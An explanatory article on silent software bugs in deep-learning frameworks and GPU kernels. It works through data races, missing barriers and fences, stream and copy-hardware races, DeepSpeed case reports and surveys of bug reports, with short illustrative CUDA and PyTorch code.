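# Software bugs in deep-learning frameworks and accelerator kernels, and their effects on model behaviour

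## How accelerator programs run and how they fail without an error message

Software bugs in deep-learning frameworks and accelerator kernels are faults in the software between a developer's neural-network code and the chip that does the arithmetic. An accelerator is a chip that performs many calculations at once, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). A framework, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or vLLM, is software that builds, trains or serves networks on these chips. A kernel is a program that many threads run in parallel on the accelerator, for example to multiply two matrices.

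Some of these faults crash the program, while others let it run to the end with wrong numbers. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) studies silent errors, which are bugs that give wrong results with no crash, hang or error message. Its opening example is a toy TensorFlow model that scored 100% accuracy after training. When the user saved the model, loaded it straight back and tested it on the same four data points, the accuracy was 50%, and no error message appeared.

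This arithmetic produces a network's weights during training and its answers each time someone uses the model, so a silent error can in principle change either. It is much harder to establish whether real errors often do so, and whether the change affects behaviour such as declining a dangerous request.

### From a line of Python to a running kernel

A training step runs the network forward on some data, works backward to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. These computations are made up of operators such as matrix multiplication, each of which a PyTorch developer writes as a short Python call. A component called the dispatcher then picks the kernel to run. According to ezyang (2020), a PyTorch developer, it keeps a table of implementations for every operator, with separate entries for CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and other purposes. PyTorch has more than 3,500 built-in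 operators, counting variants. The same line of Python therefore runs different code on different hardware, and one implementation of an operator can have a bug while the others are correct.

Developers can also pass a section of Python code to a compiler, which generates new kernels for it, often fusing several operators into one to reduce memory access. PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, generates GPU code in Triton, a language for writing kernels, according to slides by its developer Jason Ansel. A compiler bug can cause a miscompilation, in which correct source code becomes a program that computes something else, and developers can't find the error by reading the Python.

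Either way, the CPU then launches a kernel on the GPU. The launch call returns at once, often before the kernel has started, according to NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution*. The call adds the kernel to a stream, a queue of GPU operations that run in order, and the Python program continues. Operations in different streams may overlap, so the programmer has to state where one must wait for another. In an example of this mistake from PyTorch's *CUDA semantics*, one stream fills a matrix with random numbers and a second stream sums it, with no wait between them. The sum may start before the matrix is full, in which case the total is computed partly from whatever the memory held before.

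NVIDIA warns that an error inside a stream may not reach the program until the program next synchronises with that stream, and suggests a debugging setting that makes the CPU wait after every launch. The setting helps find a kernel that crashes, but it also removes the overlap between streams that causes a race, so a wrong number produced by the race can disappear when the setting is on.

Kernels can also fail without an error message because they have no return value. A kernel's numerical results reach the CPU only through what it writes into GPU memory, as NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* explains. If it writes a plausible but wrong number to the right address, the next kernel uses that number as ordinary input.

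### Threads, blocks and memory

A launch starts many threads, often millions, that all run the same code. Each thread uses its own index to work out which data to handle. In NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, 32 threads form a warp and execute together. A set of warps forms a thread block, and all the blocks of one launch form a grid. A GPU may have tens or hundreds of streaming multiprocessors, and it runs each block on one of them. Blocks may run in any order, at the same time or one after another, so, with some exceptions, a thread must not depend on a result from another block of the same launch.

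Threads exchange data through two main kinds of memory. Every thread on the GPU can access global memory, which holds tens to a couple of hundred gigabytes. Only the threads of one block can access that block's shared memory, which is typically tens of kilobytes but is faster because it sits on the multiprocessor. Fast kernels therefore copy a piece of data from global to shared memory and let the whole block work on the copy. Threads then read values that other threads loaded, so the order of the loads and reads matters.

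In one of NVIDIA's teaching examples, each thread in a block of 128 copies one number into shared memory, and then thread 0 adds up all 128 and writes out the total. The two steps are separated by a barrier, an instruction that makes every thread in a group wait until all have reached it. Without the barrier, thread 0 could start adding before another warp has copied its 32 numbers. It would then add whatever those 32 slots held before, and the program would finish normally.

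Barriers are one of several tools for imposing order. An atomic operation reads a memory location, changes the value and writes it back as one indivisible step, so many threads can add to the same total without losing any additions. A fence fixes the order in which one thread's writes become visible to others, but it does not make the thread wait until they are visible, as an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is __threadfence(); useful at all?* points out. Another forum thread, *Trying to understand memory fence function example*, discusses an example from NVIDIA's programming guide that shows why a sum across blocks needs a fence. Each block stores its partial sum and then raises a counter, and the last block to do so adds the partial sums together. Without a fence between storing and counting, the counter may rise first, and the last block may add up out-of-date values.

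Older NVIDIA GPUs ran the threads of a warp in lockstep, and many programmers relied on this and left out synchronisation within a warp. Since the Volta generation, those threads can advance independently, so a kernel that gave correct results on an older chip can give wrong ones on a newer chip with no change to its source. NVIDIA's *Advanced Kernel Programming* warns that this can break older code and tells developers to add explicit warp barriers.

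### Data races

A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes, and nothing orders the two accesses. *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (Nayak, Ghosh and Basu, 2026) gives almost the same definition. The usual example is a lost update, in which two threads each try to add 1 to a total of 0 by reading the total, adding 1 and writing the result back. If both read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and the total ends at 1 instead of the 2 that atomic additions would have given.

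The formal rule in NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Memory Model* adds a condition about scope, the set of threads for which an operation is atomic. In its example, a thread writes the value 42 and then sets a flag to tell a thread in another block that the value is ready. Both threads use atomic operations on the flag, but the writer's operation is atomic only within its own block, so the threads still race.

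Under that rule, a program with a race has undefined behaviour, meaning that the language guarantees nothing about the outcome. NVIDIA's *Memory Model* for Tile IR, the compiler-level language for kernels that work on whole blocks of data at a time, has the same rule. A racing thread is therefore not guaranteed to read either the old value or the new one. The compiler may assume that no race exists, so it may reorder accesses or keep a stale copy in a register.

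Races are also intermittent. According to Nayak and colleagues, a race may appear only with particular inputs or a particular order of loads and stores, and may stay hidden in most runs of a faulty program. A kernel can therefore pass its tests repeatedly and still contain a race. The broader term *synchronisation error* covers any missing, misplaced or wrong ordering between parallel operations, including races inside a kernel and between streams.

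### Rounding

Correct programs can also disagree with each other. A 32-bit floating-point number carries about seven significant decimal digits, and near 100,000,000 the values it can represent lie 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore rounds back to 100,000,000, and the order of a sum affects its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Differences that arise this way are *rounding-order variation*. They are usually tiny and are not bugs in themselves. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes adding eight numbers, four positive and their four negatives, in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the computer produced 102 different answers, all within about 0.0000000000000001 of zero.

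Parallel kernels split long sums among threads, so the order of addition can vary. When threads add to a common total by atomic operations, every addition takes place, but NVIDIA leaves the order undefined, and it depends on which thread gets there first. Small differences between runs of a language model can have another cause, although they are commonly all blamed on this effect. A language model's forward pass usually contains no atomic additions, and when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. On a busy server, however, the number of requests processed together changes, and kernels that lack batch invariance may split their sums differently for different numbers of requests.

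If a forward pass gives different bits on the same inputs, in the same batch, with the same software and chip, rounding order is a less likely explanation than people tend to assume, and it is worth checking for a race condition. This inference is weaker in training, because the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used set of attention kernels, commonly relies on atomic additions, so some run-to-run difference there is normal.

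### Four causes of a slightly different number

When an engineer runs the same computation twice, or on two systems, the outputs may disagree in the fourth decimal place. The cause could be rounding order or a synchronisation error. It could also be a deterministic logic error or a miscompilation, where the program computes the wrong thing in the same way every time, for instance because an index is off by one. The remaining possibility is silent data corruption, where faulty hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error, though the software may be correct.

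| Cause | Does an identical rerun agree? | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding-order variation | Usually, unless atomic additions set the order | Recompute in higher precision; both answers should lie close to the result |
| Synchronisation error | Sometimes; it may agree for thousands of runs | Look for unordered accesses with a race detector |
| Logic error or miscompilation | Yes | Compare with an independent implementation, or compile without optimisation |
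| Silent data corruption | Depends on the defect | Run the same program on another chip |

None of these checks is conclusive alone. For example, adding a barrier may make a discrepancy disappear because it fixed a race, or only because it changed the timing.

Rounding-order variation makes the other causes hard to notice because it rules out the simplest test, exact equality. Developers have to compare results within a tolerance, and the tolerance must be wide because they often trade precision for speed. For example, PyTorch's TF32 mode rounds the inputs of a matrix multiplication. In PyTorch's own benchmark on an A100 GPU, this mode was about seven times faster, but the largest error, relative to the average size of the entries, rose from 0.000039 to 0.0022. A tolerance wide enough for TF32 also allows errors of that size from any other source. People who have seen many harmless discrepancies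 also tend to attribute the next one to rounding.

A race can produce results outside the range that rounding allows. Suppose all 128 inputs in NVIDIA's example equal 1. Floating point adds small whole numbers exactly, so every order of addition gives 128. If thread 0 misses one warp's numbers and finds zeros in their place, it gets 96. A test with inputs like these rules out rounding as the cause of a wrong total. With ordinary random inputs, the same omission might shift the total only slightly, and the test might pass.

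### Why networks tolerate wrong numbers

In most software, a wrong intermediate value soon causes visible problems. Neural networks can tolerate many wrong values, partly because each value inside a network is a sum of many terms. A sum of 4,096 products of similar size and random sign is typically √4,096 = 64 times as large as one product, so losing one product changes the sum by about 1.6% of its usual size, and losing 32 changes it by about 9%. That sum is then one of thousands of inputs to the next layer, where its error is even smaller relative to the combined input.

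The final step of a language model can also hide errors. If the model always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word), an error changes the choice only if it is large enough to put another token on top. When two tokens are nearly tied, a very small error can swap them, and the rest of the answer may then change because each token affects the choice of later ones.

Training can tolerate both occasional and constant errors. It computes each update from a small random sample of the data, so the updates are noisy even when every kernel is correct, and later updates can undo the damage from an occasional bad one. When an error is constant, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss (a measure of the model's error) with the fault in place, and can partly compensate for it. The model may then appear to work normally until someone runs it on software without the fault.

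Tambon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some deliberately inserted bugs left a model's accuracy unchanged. Training loss and benchmark scores, the measures people watch most closely, are therefore unreliable for detecting bugs. Both are averages, so a fault that affects only prompts of a certain length can alter many individual answers and barely change either measure. There is also usually no known right answer to compare with, as there would be for a payroll calculation. Tambon and colleagues observe that even when a score does look odd, users may suspect their own code before they suspect the framework.

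This robustness has limits. An error in a number's exponent can make the number enormous, and one invalid value can spread through a whole layer. People are more likely to notice such failures than a small, steady bias.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Surveys of bug reports can show which faults occur and which parts of the software they come from, but not how many faults went unnoticed. Trials of race detectors measure how many known races a tool finds in given code and how many false alarms it raises. They do not show how those races would affect a model. Comparing a kernel's output with that of a reference run, a trusted execution of the same computation, can measure how wrong the output is.

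Case reports, in which engineers trace a failed training run or a stream of bad answers to a particular fault, are the most direct evidence of effects on actual models. A well-documented case proves that a fault can have such an effect, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and engineers publish few of the cases they find. In controlled experiments, researchers deliberately alter the arithmetic and compare models that otherwise match, which is the best way to measure the size of an effect. However, Tambon and colleagues caution that inserted faults do not necessarily resemble the ones that occur in practice. To learn whether a fault affects safety, researchers have to measure refusals and similar behaviour directly, with and without the fault, because a model can keep its average score while its answers to particular requests change.

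## The kinds of synchronisation error, with code

A memory model is the set of rules for when one thread's write becomes visible to another. Developers can read a kernel's code against these rules and find races that its tests missed. Reading the code can show that a wrong result is possible, but not how often it occurs.

The rules are stricter than many programmers expect, because it is not enough for instructions to run in the right order. Yang, in *GPU Memory Consistency Model*, a personal blog post by an NVIDIA engineer, gives an example in which thread A stores a number and then signals thread B to load it. B's load runs after A's store, but the new number may still be on its way to memory, so B can get the old one. The program has to order the memory accesses as well as the instructions. A block barrier does both, but only for the ordinary threads of one block. Other pairs of accesses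 need other tools:

| Where the two accesses come from | What puts them in order |
|---|---|
| Two threads of one warp | A warp barrier |
| Two warps of one block | A block barrier |
| Two blocks | An atomic flag or a lock, with fences that cover the whole GPU |
| Two streams, or the GPU and the CPU | A wait on the stream or an event |
| An ordinary thread and the chip's copy hardware | A special fence, together with a barrier |

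### Missing barriers around shared memory

In CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, `__syncthreads()` is the barrier for a whole block. The simplest error is to leave it out between writing shared memory and reading it. Johannes Gäßler fixed a case in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, with the one-line patch *CUDA: fix race condition in MMQ stream-k fixup* (2025). In simplified form, the repaired code is:

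```
// t is the thread's index within its block
for (int j = t; j < n; j += num_threads)
    ids[j] = source[j];     // the block fills a shared list together
__syncthreads();            // the line the patch added
// threads then use entries that other threads wrote
```

The list appears to hold the positions where results belong. If so, a thread that read it too early could have written a correct result to the wrong position.

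NVIDIA calls this a read-after-write hazard, because the read has to come after the write. Programmers more easily overlook the write-after-read hazard, in which a thread overwrites memory that another thread is still reading. In the following loop, each of two warps adds up its share of some numbers, stores the partial sum in a shared buffer, and reads both partial sums to get the total.

```
__shared__ float part[2];

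for (int step = 0; step < steps; step++) {
    float s = sum_of_my_warp(step);
    if (lane == 0) part[warp] = s;     // one thread per warp stores the sum
    __syncthreads();                   // barrier A: both sums are stored
    float total = part[0] + part[1];   // every thread reads both
    use(total);

// barrier B belongs here
}
```

Barrier A prevents a warp from reading before both sums are in place, but nothing prevents a fast warp from starting the next step while a slow one is still reading. Suppose the partial sums are 3 and 5, and warp 0's next partial sum is 10:

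| Time | Warp 0 | Warp 1 | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | writes 3 | writes 5 | 3, 5 |
| 2 | passes barrier A | passes barrier A | 3, 5 |
| 3 | reads 3 + 5 = 8 | has not read yet | 3, 5 |
| 4 | starts the next step and writes 10 | has not read yet | 10, 5 |
| 5 | waits at barrier A | reads 10 + 5 = 15 | 10, 5 |

Both warps should have the total 8, but warp 1 has 15. If the kernel divides a row of numbers by the total, it divides half of the row by 8 and the other half by 15. Warp 1 then stores its next sum and reaches barrier A. The next total may be correct again, and the program finishes normally.

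A second `__syncthreads()` at the position of barrier B fixes the error, because warp 0 then cannot write 10 until warp 1 has read the 3. Another fix is double-buffering, which alternates between two buffers. Warp 0 then writes 10 into the other buffer. Before it can return to the first one, it must pass barrier A again, and warp 1 reaches that barrier only after finishing its earlier read. Double-buffering needs one fewer barrier per step but twice the memory.

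In 2026, the llama.cpp developers fixed a write-after-read hazard and a related error in `ssm_scan_f32`, a kernel for state-space models, a type of network that processes text by updating an internal state from token to token. According to the project's release notes, *CUDA: Fix ssm_scan_f32 data-races*, the kernel lacked two barriers. It needed one before reusing the scratch memory of a loading routine from CUB, an NVIDIA code library whose documentation requires a barrier there. It needed the other between reading shared memory in one loop iteration and writing to it in the next, as in the two-warp example, and the notes mention double-buffering as an alternative. The notes give no example of a wrong output, so the fix is evidence that races were possible, but not that they changed any model's answers. A wrong value in such a kernel could still have lasting effects, because the kernel computes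 each state from the one before.

A barrier can also be in the wrong place. NVIDIA allows `__syncthreads()` inside an `if` only when the condition has the same value for every thread in the block. The following code breaks that rule:

```
if (t > 0) {
    __syncthreads();         // thread 0 never gets here
    out[t] = buf[t - 1];
}
```

The behaviour is undefined, so the kernel may hang, which someone will notice, or continue with wrong values. Moving the barrier above the `if` fixes the bug because all threads then reach the barrier.

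### Races within a warp

Threads in a warp often add up their values as a tree. In each round, every thread adds a value from another thread's slot to its own, and the distance between the slots halves. NVIDIA's *Using CUDA Warp-Level Primitives* shows a faulty version, which can be shortened to a loop:

```
// s holds 32 values followed by 16 zeros
for (int d = 16; d > 0; d /= 2) {
    s[t] += s[t + d];        // read two slots, write one
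    __syncwarp();            // barrier for the warp
}
```

The code has a race condition despite the barrier in every round, because the line above the barrier both reads and writes, and other threads read the slots it changes. This was harmless on GPUs before Volta, where all 32 threads ran in lockstep and finished reading before any of them wrote. From Volta onward, one thread may write to a slot before another has read it.

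If all 32 values are 1, the result should be 32. After the first round, slots 0 to 15 hold 2 and slots 16 to 31 still hold 1. In the second round, thread 0 should add the 2 in slot 8 to its own 2 and get 4. But if thread 8 has already added slot 16 to its own slot, slot 8 holds 3 and thread 0 gets 5. Thread 0's sum now includes the value from slot 16 twice, and if nothing else goes wrong, the final result is 33.

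The repair separates reading from writing:

```
float v = s[t];
for (int d = 16; d > 0; d /= 2) {
    v += s[t + d];   __syncwarp();    // all threads have read
    s[t] = v;        __syncwarp();    // all threads have written
}
```

NVIDIA's published fix starts with `v = 0` instead of the thread's own value, so it leaves out the first 16 numbers and returns 16 in this example. This is a logic error rather than a race, so it gives the same wrong answer every time.

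Threads in a warp can also exchange values directly, without shared memory, through instructions that take a list of the participating threads. Some programmers fill in this list by querying the GPU for the threads running together at that moment. NVIDIA warns against this because threads that took the same branch may not reach the exchange together, so the code may produce several partial sums instead of one total. The program has to compute the list from its own logic before the branch. A barrier just before the exchange does not solve the problem, because threads may separate again immediately after it.

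For code that gives different results on Volta and later chips, NVIDIA suggests recompiling with an option that restores the older scheduling. If recompiling a module this way removes the difference, that module probably relies on lockstep execution.

### Races between thread blocks

The blocks of an ordinary launch have no barrier in common, so they have to communicate through global memory. The usual method is a flag. In simplified form, the correct version of NVIDIA's example with the value 42 is:

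```
// Block 0
data = 42;
flag.store(1, release);

// Block 1
while (flag.load(acquire) != 1) { }
use(data);
```

The `release` and `acquire` orderings make this safe. A release store guarantees that a thread which sees the new flag value through an acquire load also sees everything the writer stored before setting the flag. The acquire load keeps later reads from taking effect before the load does. If the programmer writes `relaxed` in both places, the flag is still written and read correctly, but it no longer orders other memory accesses, so Block 1 can see the flag at 1 and still read the old value of `data`.

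Without a flag, the order of two writes is uncertain. In another of NVIDIA's examples, X starts at 1 and Y at 2. One thread sets X to 10 and then Y to 20, while a second thread reads Y and then X. The second thread might read the new Y, 20, and the old X, 1, as if Y had been written first.

Usually a whole block has results to pass on, and the flag then needs a barrier on each side:

```
// Producer block
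out[t] = value;                        // every thread writes its part
__syncthreads();                       // all parts are written
if (t == 0) flag.store(1, release);

// Consumer block
if (t == 0)
    while (flag.load(acquire) != 1) { }
__syncthreads();                       // the others wait for thread 0
use(out[t]);
```

Without the producer's barrier, thread 0 may raise the flag while other threads are still writing. Without the consumer's barrier, only thread 0 waits, and the other threads may read too early. With both barriers, the ordering guarantees combine to make the code correct. The producer's barrier orders its block's writes before its thread 0 raises the flag, the flag orders that thread before the consumer's thread 0, and the consumer's barrier extends the order to the rest of its block.

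Yang describes this pattern in megakernels, which run several layers of a language model in one launch to save time. Separate launches in one stream run in order, but in a megakernel the programmer has to write that ordering by hand, which creates more places to make a mistake.

### Fences and locks in the wrong order

A lock lets only one thread at a time work on shared data. Nayak and colleagues describe the standard way to build one on a GPU. To take the lock, a thread changes a variable from 0 to 1 with an atomic operation and then executes a fence. To release it, the thread executes a fence and then sets the variable back to 0.

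```
while (atomicCAS(&lock, 0, 1) != 0) { }   // take the lock
__threadfence();
total = total + mine;                     // total is volatile
__threadfence();                          // must come before the next line
atomicExch(&lock, 0);                     // free the lock
```

Suppose the programmer swaps the last two lines, so that the thread frees the lock before the fence. The total starts at 0. Thread A adds 3 and frees the lock, but its write is not yet visible to other blocks. Thread B takes the lock, still reads 0, adds 5 and writes 5 instead of 8. The program loses A's addition even though the two threads never held the lock at the same time.

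A lock also fails if two threads protect the same data with different lock variables, because each can then take its own lock without waiting. This can happen when a program uses an index to choose among many locks.

Another mistake is choosing too narrow a scope. Wider scopes are slower, which encourages this mistake, and NVIDIA therefore advises developers to use the narrowest scope possible. But block scope is enough only while the threads stay in the same block. If someone later splits the work across two blocks, an operation with block scope no longer covers both threads, even though the line containing it has not changed.

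### Races between streams and with the CPU

A kernel can be correct on its own and still race with another operation. The last-block sum from NVIDIA's programming guide, which the forum thread *Questions about cuda memory model* reproduces in part, counts finished blocks in a global variable. If a program launches this kernel in two streams at once, both launches use the same counter. With four blocks in each launch, two from each may finish before the rest. The fourth block to finish then reads a count of three and computes the final sum, although two blocks from its own launch have not yet stored their partial sums.

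Copies between GPU and CPU memory cause a simpler race. In PyTorch, the option `non_blocking=True` lets the Python program continue before a copy has finished:

```
y = x.to("cpu", non_blocking=True)    # x is on the GPU
torch.cuda.synchronize()              # without this line, y may be incomplete
print(y.mean())
```

Moens (2024), in *A guide on good usage of non_blocking and pin_memory() in PyTorch*, tested this with data whose average should be 500,000. The check failed on the first attempt without the synchronising line, but passed on all 100 attempts with it.

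Copying from the CPU to the GPU is usually safe, except from pinned memory, which the operating system may not move to disk and which the GPU can therefore read directly. Moens filled a pinned array with ones, started copying it to the GPU and then set the original to zero. On the second attempt, the GPU's copy was no longer all ones. The same test with ordinary memory passed 100 times, because CUDA handles the synchronisation in that case. A data-loading program that refills a pinned buffer before the copy finishes could therefore mix two batches of training data, and every number would still look valid.

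Freed memory can cause a race too. To save time, PyTorch's allocator keeps memory that a program no longer needs and hands it out again without waiting for the GPU. It needs to know if a second stream is still using that memory:

```
buf = compute_gradients()             # on the main stream
side.wait_stream(main)                # the side stream waits for the data
with torch.cuda.stream(side):
    result = combine(buf)             # queued, perhaps not yet running
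buf.record_stream(side)               # the side stream still needs buf
del buf                               # Python has finished with it
```

Without `record_stream`, new data may overwrite the buffer before `combine` reads it. The developers of DeepSpeed, a library for training models on many GPUs, found an error of this kind when they compared its three ZeRO modes, which divide the data structures used in training among GPUs in different ways. DeepSpeed's *Fix overlap-comm buffer lifetimes* reports the same loss for all three runs in the first two steps, 11.201002 and then 11.165665. In the third step, two runs had losses of about 11.21 and 11.20, while the ZeRO-2 run had a loss of NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation).

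DeepSpeed uses a second stream so that the GPUs can exchange gradients for some layers while they compute gradients for others. This overlap needs a wait in each direction:

```
comm.wait_stream(compute)     # do not send the buffer before it is full
send(buffer)                  # runs on comm
compute.wait_stream(comm)     # do not refill the buffer before it is sent
```

An earlier version waited only before sending. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix overlap communication of ZeRO stage 1 and 2*, this caused no problem as long as the computation took longer than the communication. On a slower network, the next gradients could overwrite the buffer while it was still being sent. This is the two-warp error again, but between whole GPU operations, so the same training code could be reliable on one cluster and faulty on another.

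Code can also wait for the wrong stream. DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3 mode waited for the default stream even when another stream was producing the gradients. After the first update, some weights were NaN on some GPUs, and the affected layers changed from run to run. According to the DeepSpeed project, the race already existed, and PyTorch 2.10 made it occur reliably by changing how the backward pass uses streams.

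In another DeepSpeed case, a successful fix hid the root cause. A user's loss fell to 0 at the third training step with ZeRO-2, but not with ZeRO-3. *fix #7188*, by vinceliu, Adams and Ruwase, traced this to how two gradient buffers were swapped and added synchronisation between the streams, which solved the problem. DeepSpeed's *Fix ping-pong buffer index reset and removing redundant stream sync* later identified a different root cause. An earlier change had reset the buffer number to 0 at the wrong moment, so the buffers no longer alternated correctly. The extra synchronisation had prevented the damage only by making the streams take turns, which removed the overlap that the second buffer was meant to allow.

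*Enhancing Stability for Large Language Models Training in Constrained Bandwidth Networks* (Dai, Dharamsi and colleagues, 2024) links unstable training to potential races in ZeRO++, an extension of ZeRO designed to reduce traffic between machines.

### Races with asynchronous copy hardware

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, introduced the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), a hardware unit that copies large blocks of data between global and shared memory. One thread starts the copy, and the threads can continue with other work while it runs. This speeds up kernels, but ordinary barriers do not wait for the TMA's copies to finish.

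NVIDIA models an asynchronous operation as the work of a separate "async thread". It also distinguishes two routes to memory, called proxies. Ordinary reads and writes use the generic proxy, while TMA copies and some matrix operations use the async proxy. *Mixed-Proxy Extensions for the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* explains that NVIDIA added proxies to PTX, its low-level instruction language, because existing memory models could not describe how accelerators and special memory paths behaved. Without a proxy fence, an ordinary access and an async access to the same address have no guaranteed order, even if the ordinary one comes first in the program.

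*Race conditions in persistent kernels*, by PyTorch developers, suggests picturing all the threads of a block, with their barriers, as a single thread, and the asynchronous operations as a second thread that can race with it.

When data passes from TMA to ordinary threads, the fence is mostly automatic, because waiting for the copy to finish includes it. The programmer has to write the fence when data passes in the other direction. Many developers know to do this when threads write results to shared memory and TMA then copies them out. Without the fence, TMA may copy old values.

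The case that the PyTorch developers had missed involves reading. A persistent kernel starts a fixed number of blocks, and each of them loops over many pieces of work, called tiles. TMA loads a tile, the threads read it, and TMA loads the next tile into the same memory:

```
for (int k = 0; k < tiles; k++) {
    wait_for_copy();                  // tile k is in shared memory
    float x = tile[t];                // every thread reads its value
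    fence_proxy_async();              // 1. the fence
    __syncthreads();                  // 2. the barrier
    if (t == 0 && k + 1 < tiles)
        start_copy(tile, k + 1);      // 3. TMA overwrites the tile
    use(x);
}
```

Suppose the fence is missing. Thread 37 issues its read of tile 0 and passes the barrier, and thread 0 then starts the copy of tile 1. The barrier guarantees order only for ordinary accesses, so TMA's write may take effect before thread 37's read, even though the read was issued first. Thread 37 then gets a number from tile 1. That number is valid data, so a check for NaN or extreme values won't find the error.

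The fence also has to come before the barrier. It covers only the accesses of the thread that executes it, so every thread has to execute one. The barrier then ensures that they have all done so before thread 0 starts the copy. If a programmer puts the barrier first, thread 0 can execute its fence and start copying before another thread has reached its own.

The sample code in NVIDIA's *Work Stealing with Cluster Launch Control* has the same protection for a related feature, which lets a running block on the newer Blackwell GPUs take over the work of a block that has not started. The GPU writes its answer to each request for work into shared memory. In the sample, the threads read the answer, execute a fence and meet at a barrier before thread 0 makes the next request, whose answer will overwrite the previous one. According to the PyTorch developers, races do occur in practice when the fence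 is missing.

The developers discovered the problem when some of their own kernels occasionally gave wrong outputs. They then searched other code and fixed further cases in FBGEMM, a library of fast matrix routines, and torchao, PyTorch's library for low-precision models. NVIDIA's race detector had not reported the error. The wrong outputs are stronger evidence than code reading alone, but the developers don't report how large the errors were or whether any model's answers changed.

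Most matrix-multiplication kernels avoid this error because their ordinary threads never read the tiles. The data goes from TMA straight to the tensor cores, the chip's matrix units, which also work asynchronously and have their own fence instructions that developers tend to know. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a language model's arithmetic, is therefore usually safe. Some other kernels are safe by luck, because they execute a fence before copying out their results, and this fence may also protect the next load. Kernels in which ordinary threads read TMA-loaded tiles in a loop are the most vulnerable.

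Even specialists find parts of these rules unclear. The PyTorch developers could not determine whether one type of barrier needs a proxy fence after its initialisation, because NVIDIA's older examples included one and its newer examples do not. A researcher on safer GPU languages raised another question, which nobody had answered, in the forum thread *Understanding the CTA-local Requirements of fence.proxy.async*. Within a single block, the fence goes before the barrier, but the researcher reads the mixed-proxy paper as requiring it after the barrier when two blocks share data within a cluster, a group of blocks that can access each other's shared memory. For one combination with Blackwell's tensor cores, the researcher concludes that the fence would have to come both before and after the barrier.

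### Races that programmers tolerate

Some programmers leave races in their code on purpose, because synchronisation takes time and they expect the errors to be harmless. The best-known example in machine learning is Hogwild, a method for training on several CPU cores at once. Each core repeatedly takes a training example, computes how the weights should change and updates the shared weights without a lock:

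```
w[i] = w[i] - rate * gradient[i];
```

If two cores subtract 0.1 and 0.2 from a weight of 1.0, the result should be 0.7, but a lost update leaves 0.9 or 0.8. This resembles skipping one training example for that weight, and later updates can make up for it.

Niu, Recht, Ré and Wright (2011), in *Hogwild!*, proved that parallel training without locks can converge almost as fast as a version without conflicts under certain conditions, mainly sparsity, which means that each example changes only a few weights. If two updates each change k of n weights, chosen at random, they have k²/n weights in common on average. For 100 out of a million weights this is 0.01, so about one pair of updates in a hundred collides. In a dense network every example changes nearly all the weights, so simultaneous updates collide on almost all of them.

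The proof also assumes that each addition to a single weight is atomic, so that no addition is lost. Cores may work from a mixture of old and new weights, but only if the delay has a limit. The proof therefore supports training with slightly old values, but it doesn't justify unprotected writes in every kernel, although people sometimes use it to defend them.

Lost updates also do more harm when they follow a pattern. A language model's embedding table has one row of weights for each token, and a batch of text changes only the rows of the tokens in it. Common tokens occur many times in a batch, so their updates collide far more often than those of rare tokens. An unprotected kernel would therefore lose updates mainly for common tokens, and more training would not average this out.

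The programming language sets a further limit, because a data race in CUDA C++ is undefined behaviour whatever the algorithm could tolerate. Even a flag that many threads set to the same value is formally a race:

```
if (isnan(x)) found = 1;      // many threads may write the same 1
```

This race looks harmless on the chip because every thread writes 1, so it doesn't matter that NVIDIA leaves undefined which thread in a warp writes last. But the compiler may assume that no race exists. PTX, by contrast, does not require programs to be free of data races, so its rules also apply to programs that have them, according to *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (2019). A developer can therefore sometimes work out what a race could do by reading the PTX code, but has to check again whenever a new compiler version produces different code.

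Relaxed atomic operations are usually the better choice. They keep each read, write or addition intact without ordering accesses to different memory locations. A Hogwild-style program can use them for its updates and still let cores work with old weights, and the flag above can use a relaxed atomic write.

A race can be called benign when the programmer can list every value a read might return and show that the algorithm works with each. The NaN flag passes this test if its write is atomic and the program reads it only after the kernel has finished. Sparse training with atomic additions passes under the conditions of the proof. The two-warp sum fails because the kernel immediately uses the wrong value, 15, and no later step corrects it.

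Even an otherwise harmless race can prevent developers from comparing two training runs bit by bit, as rounding-order variation does.

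## What surveys of reported bugs show

Most open-source frameworks have a public issue tracker, usually on GitHub, where users report problems and developers discuss them. A developer with a fix submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code. To survey bugs, researchers collect hundreds of these records and label each one with a symptom and a root cause. Typically, two people label the same records separately and a third settles disagreements. The team measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Labels with a high kappa are consistent, but the diagnoses may still be wrong because both people read the same discussion.

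### How the choice of reports affects the result

Two surveys from 2025 cover the same three libraries for training and running large models on many GPUs: DeepSpeed, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) sorts 849 issues into 34 symptoms and 28 root causes. Of these issues, 49.8% arose in training or evaluation, 24.7% in installing or importing the software, and 10.1% in inference (running a trained model). The rest arose while users were connecting the GPUs or loading data and models.

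Among the 423 training and evaluation issues, the most common root causes were wrong settings (25.5%) and incompatible components (18.9%). Numerical or algorithmic problems caused 11.6%, and faulty code or kernels caused 11.1% (about 47 issues).

These shares are a poor measure of how often the libraries are at fault. Ma and colleagues wanted to study users' difficulties, so they removed issues that had a linked pull request or that developers had solved by changing the library's code. This filter excludes most confirmed library defects.

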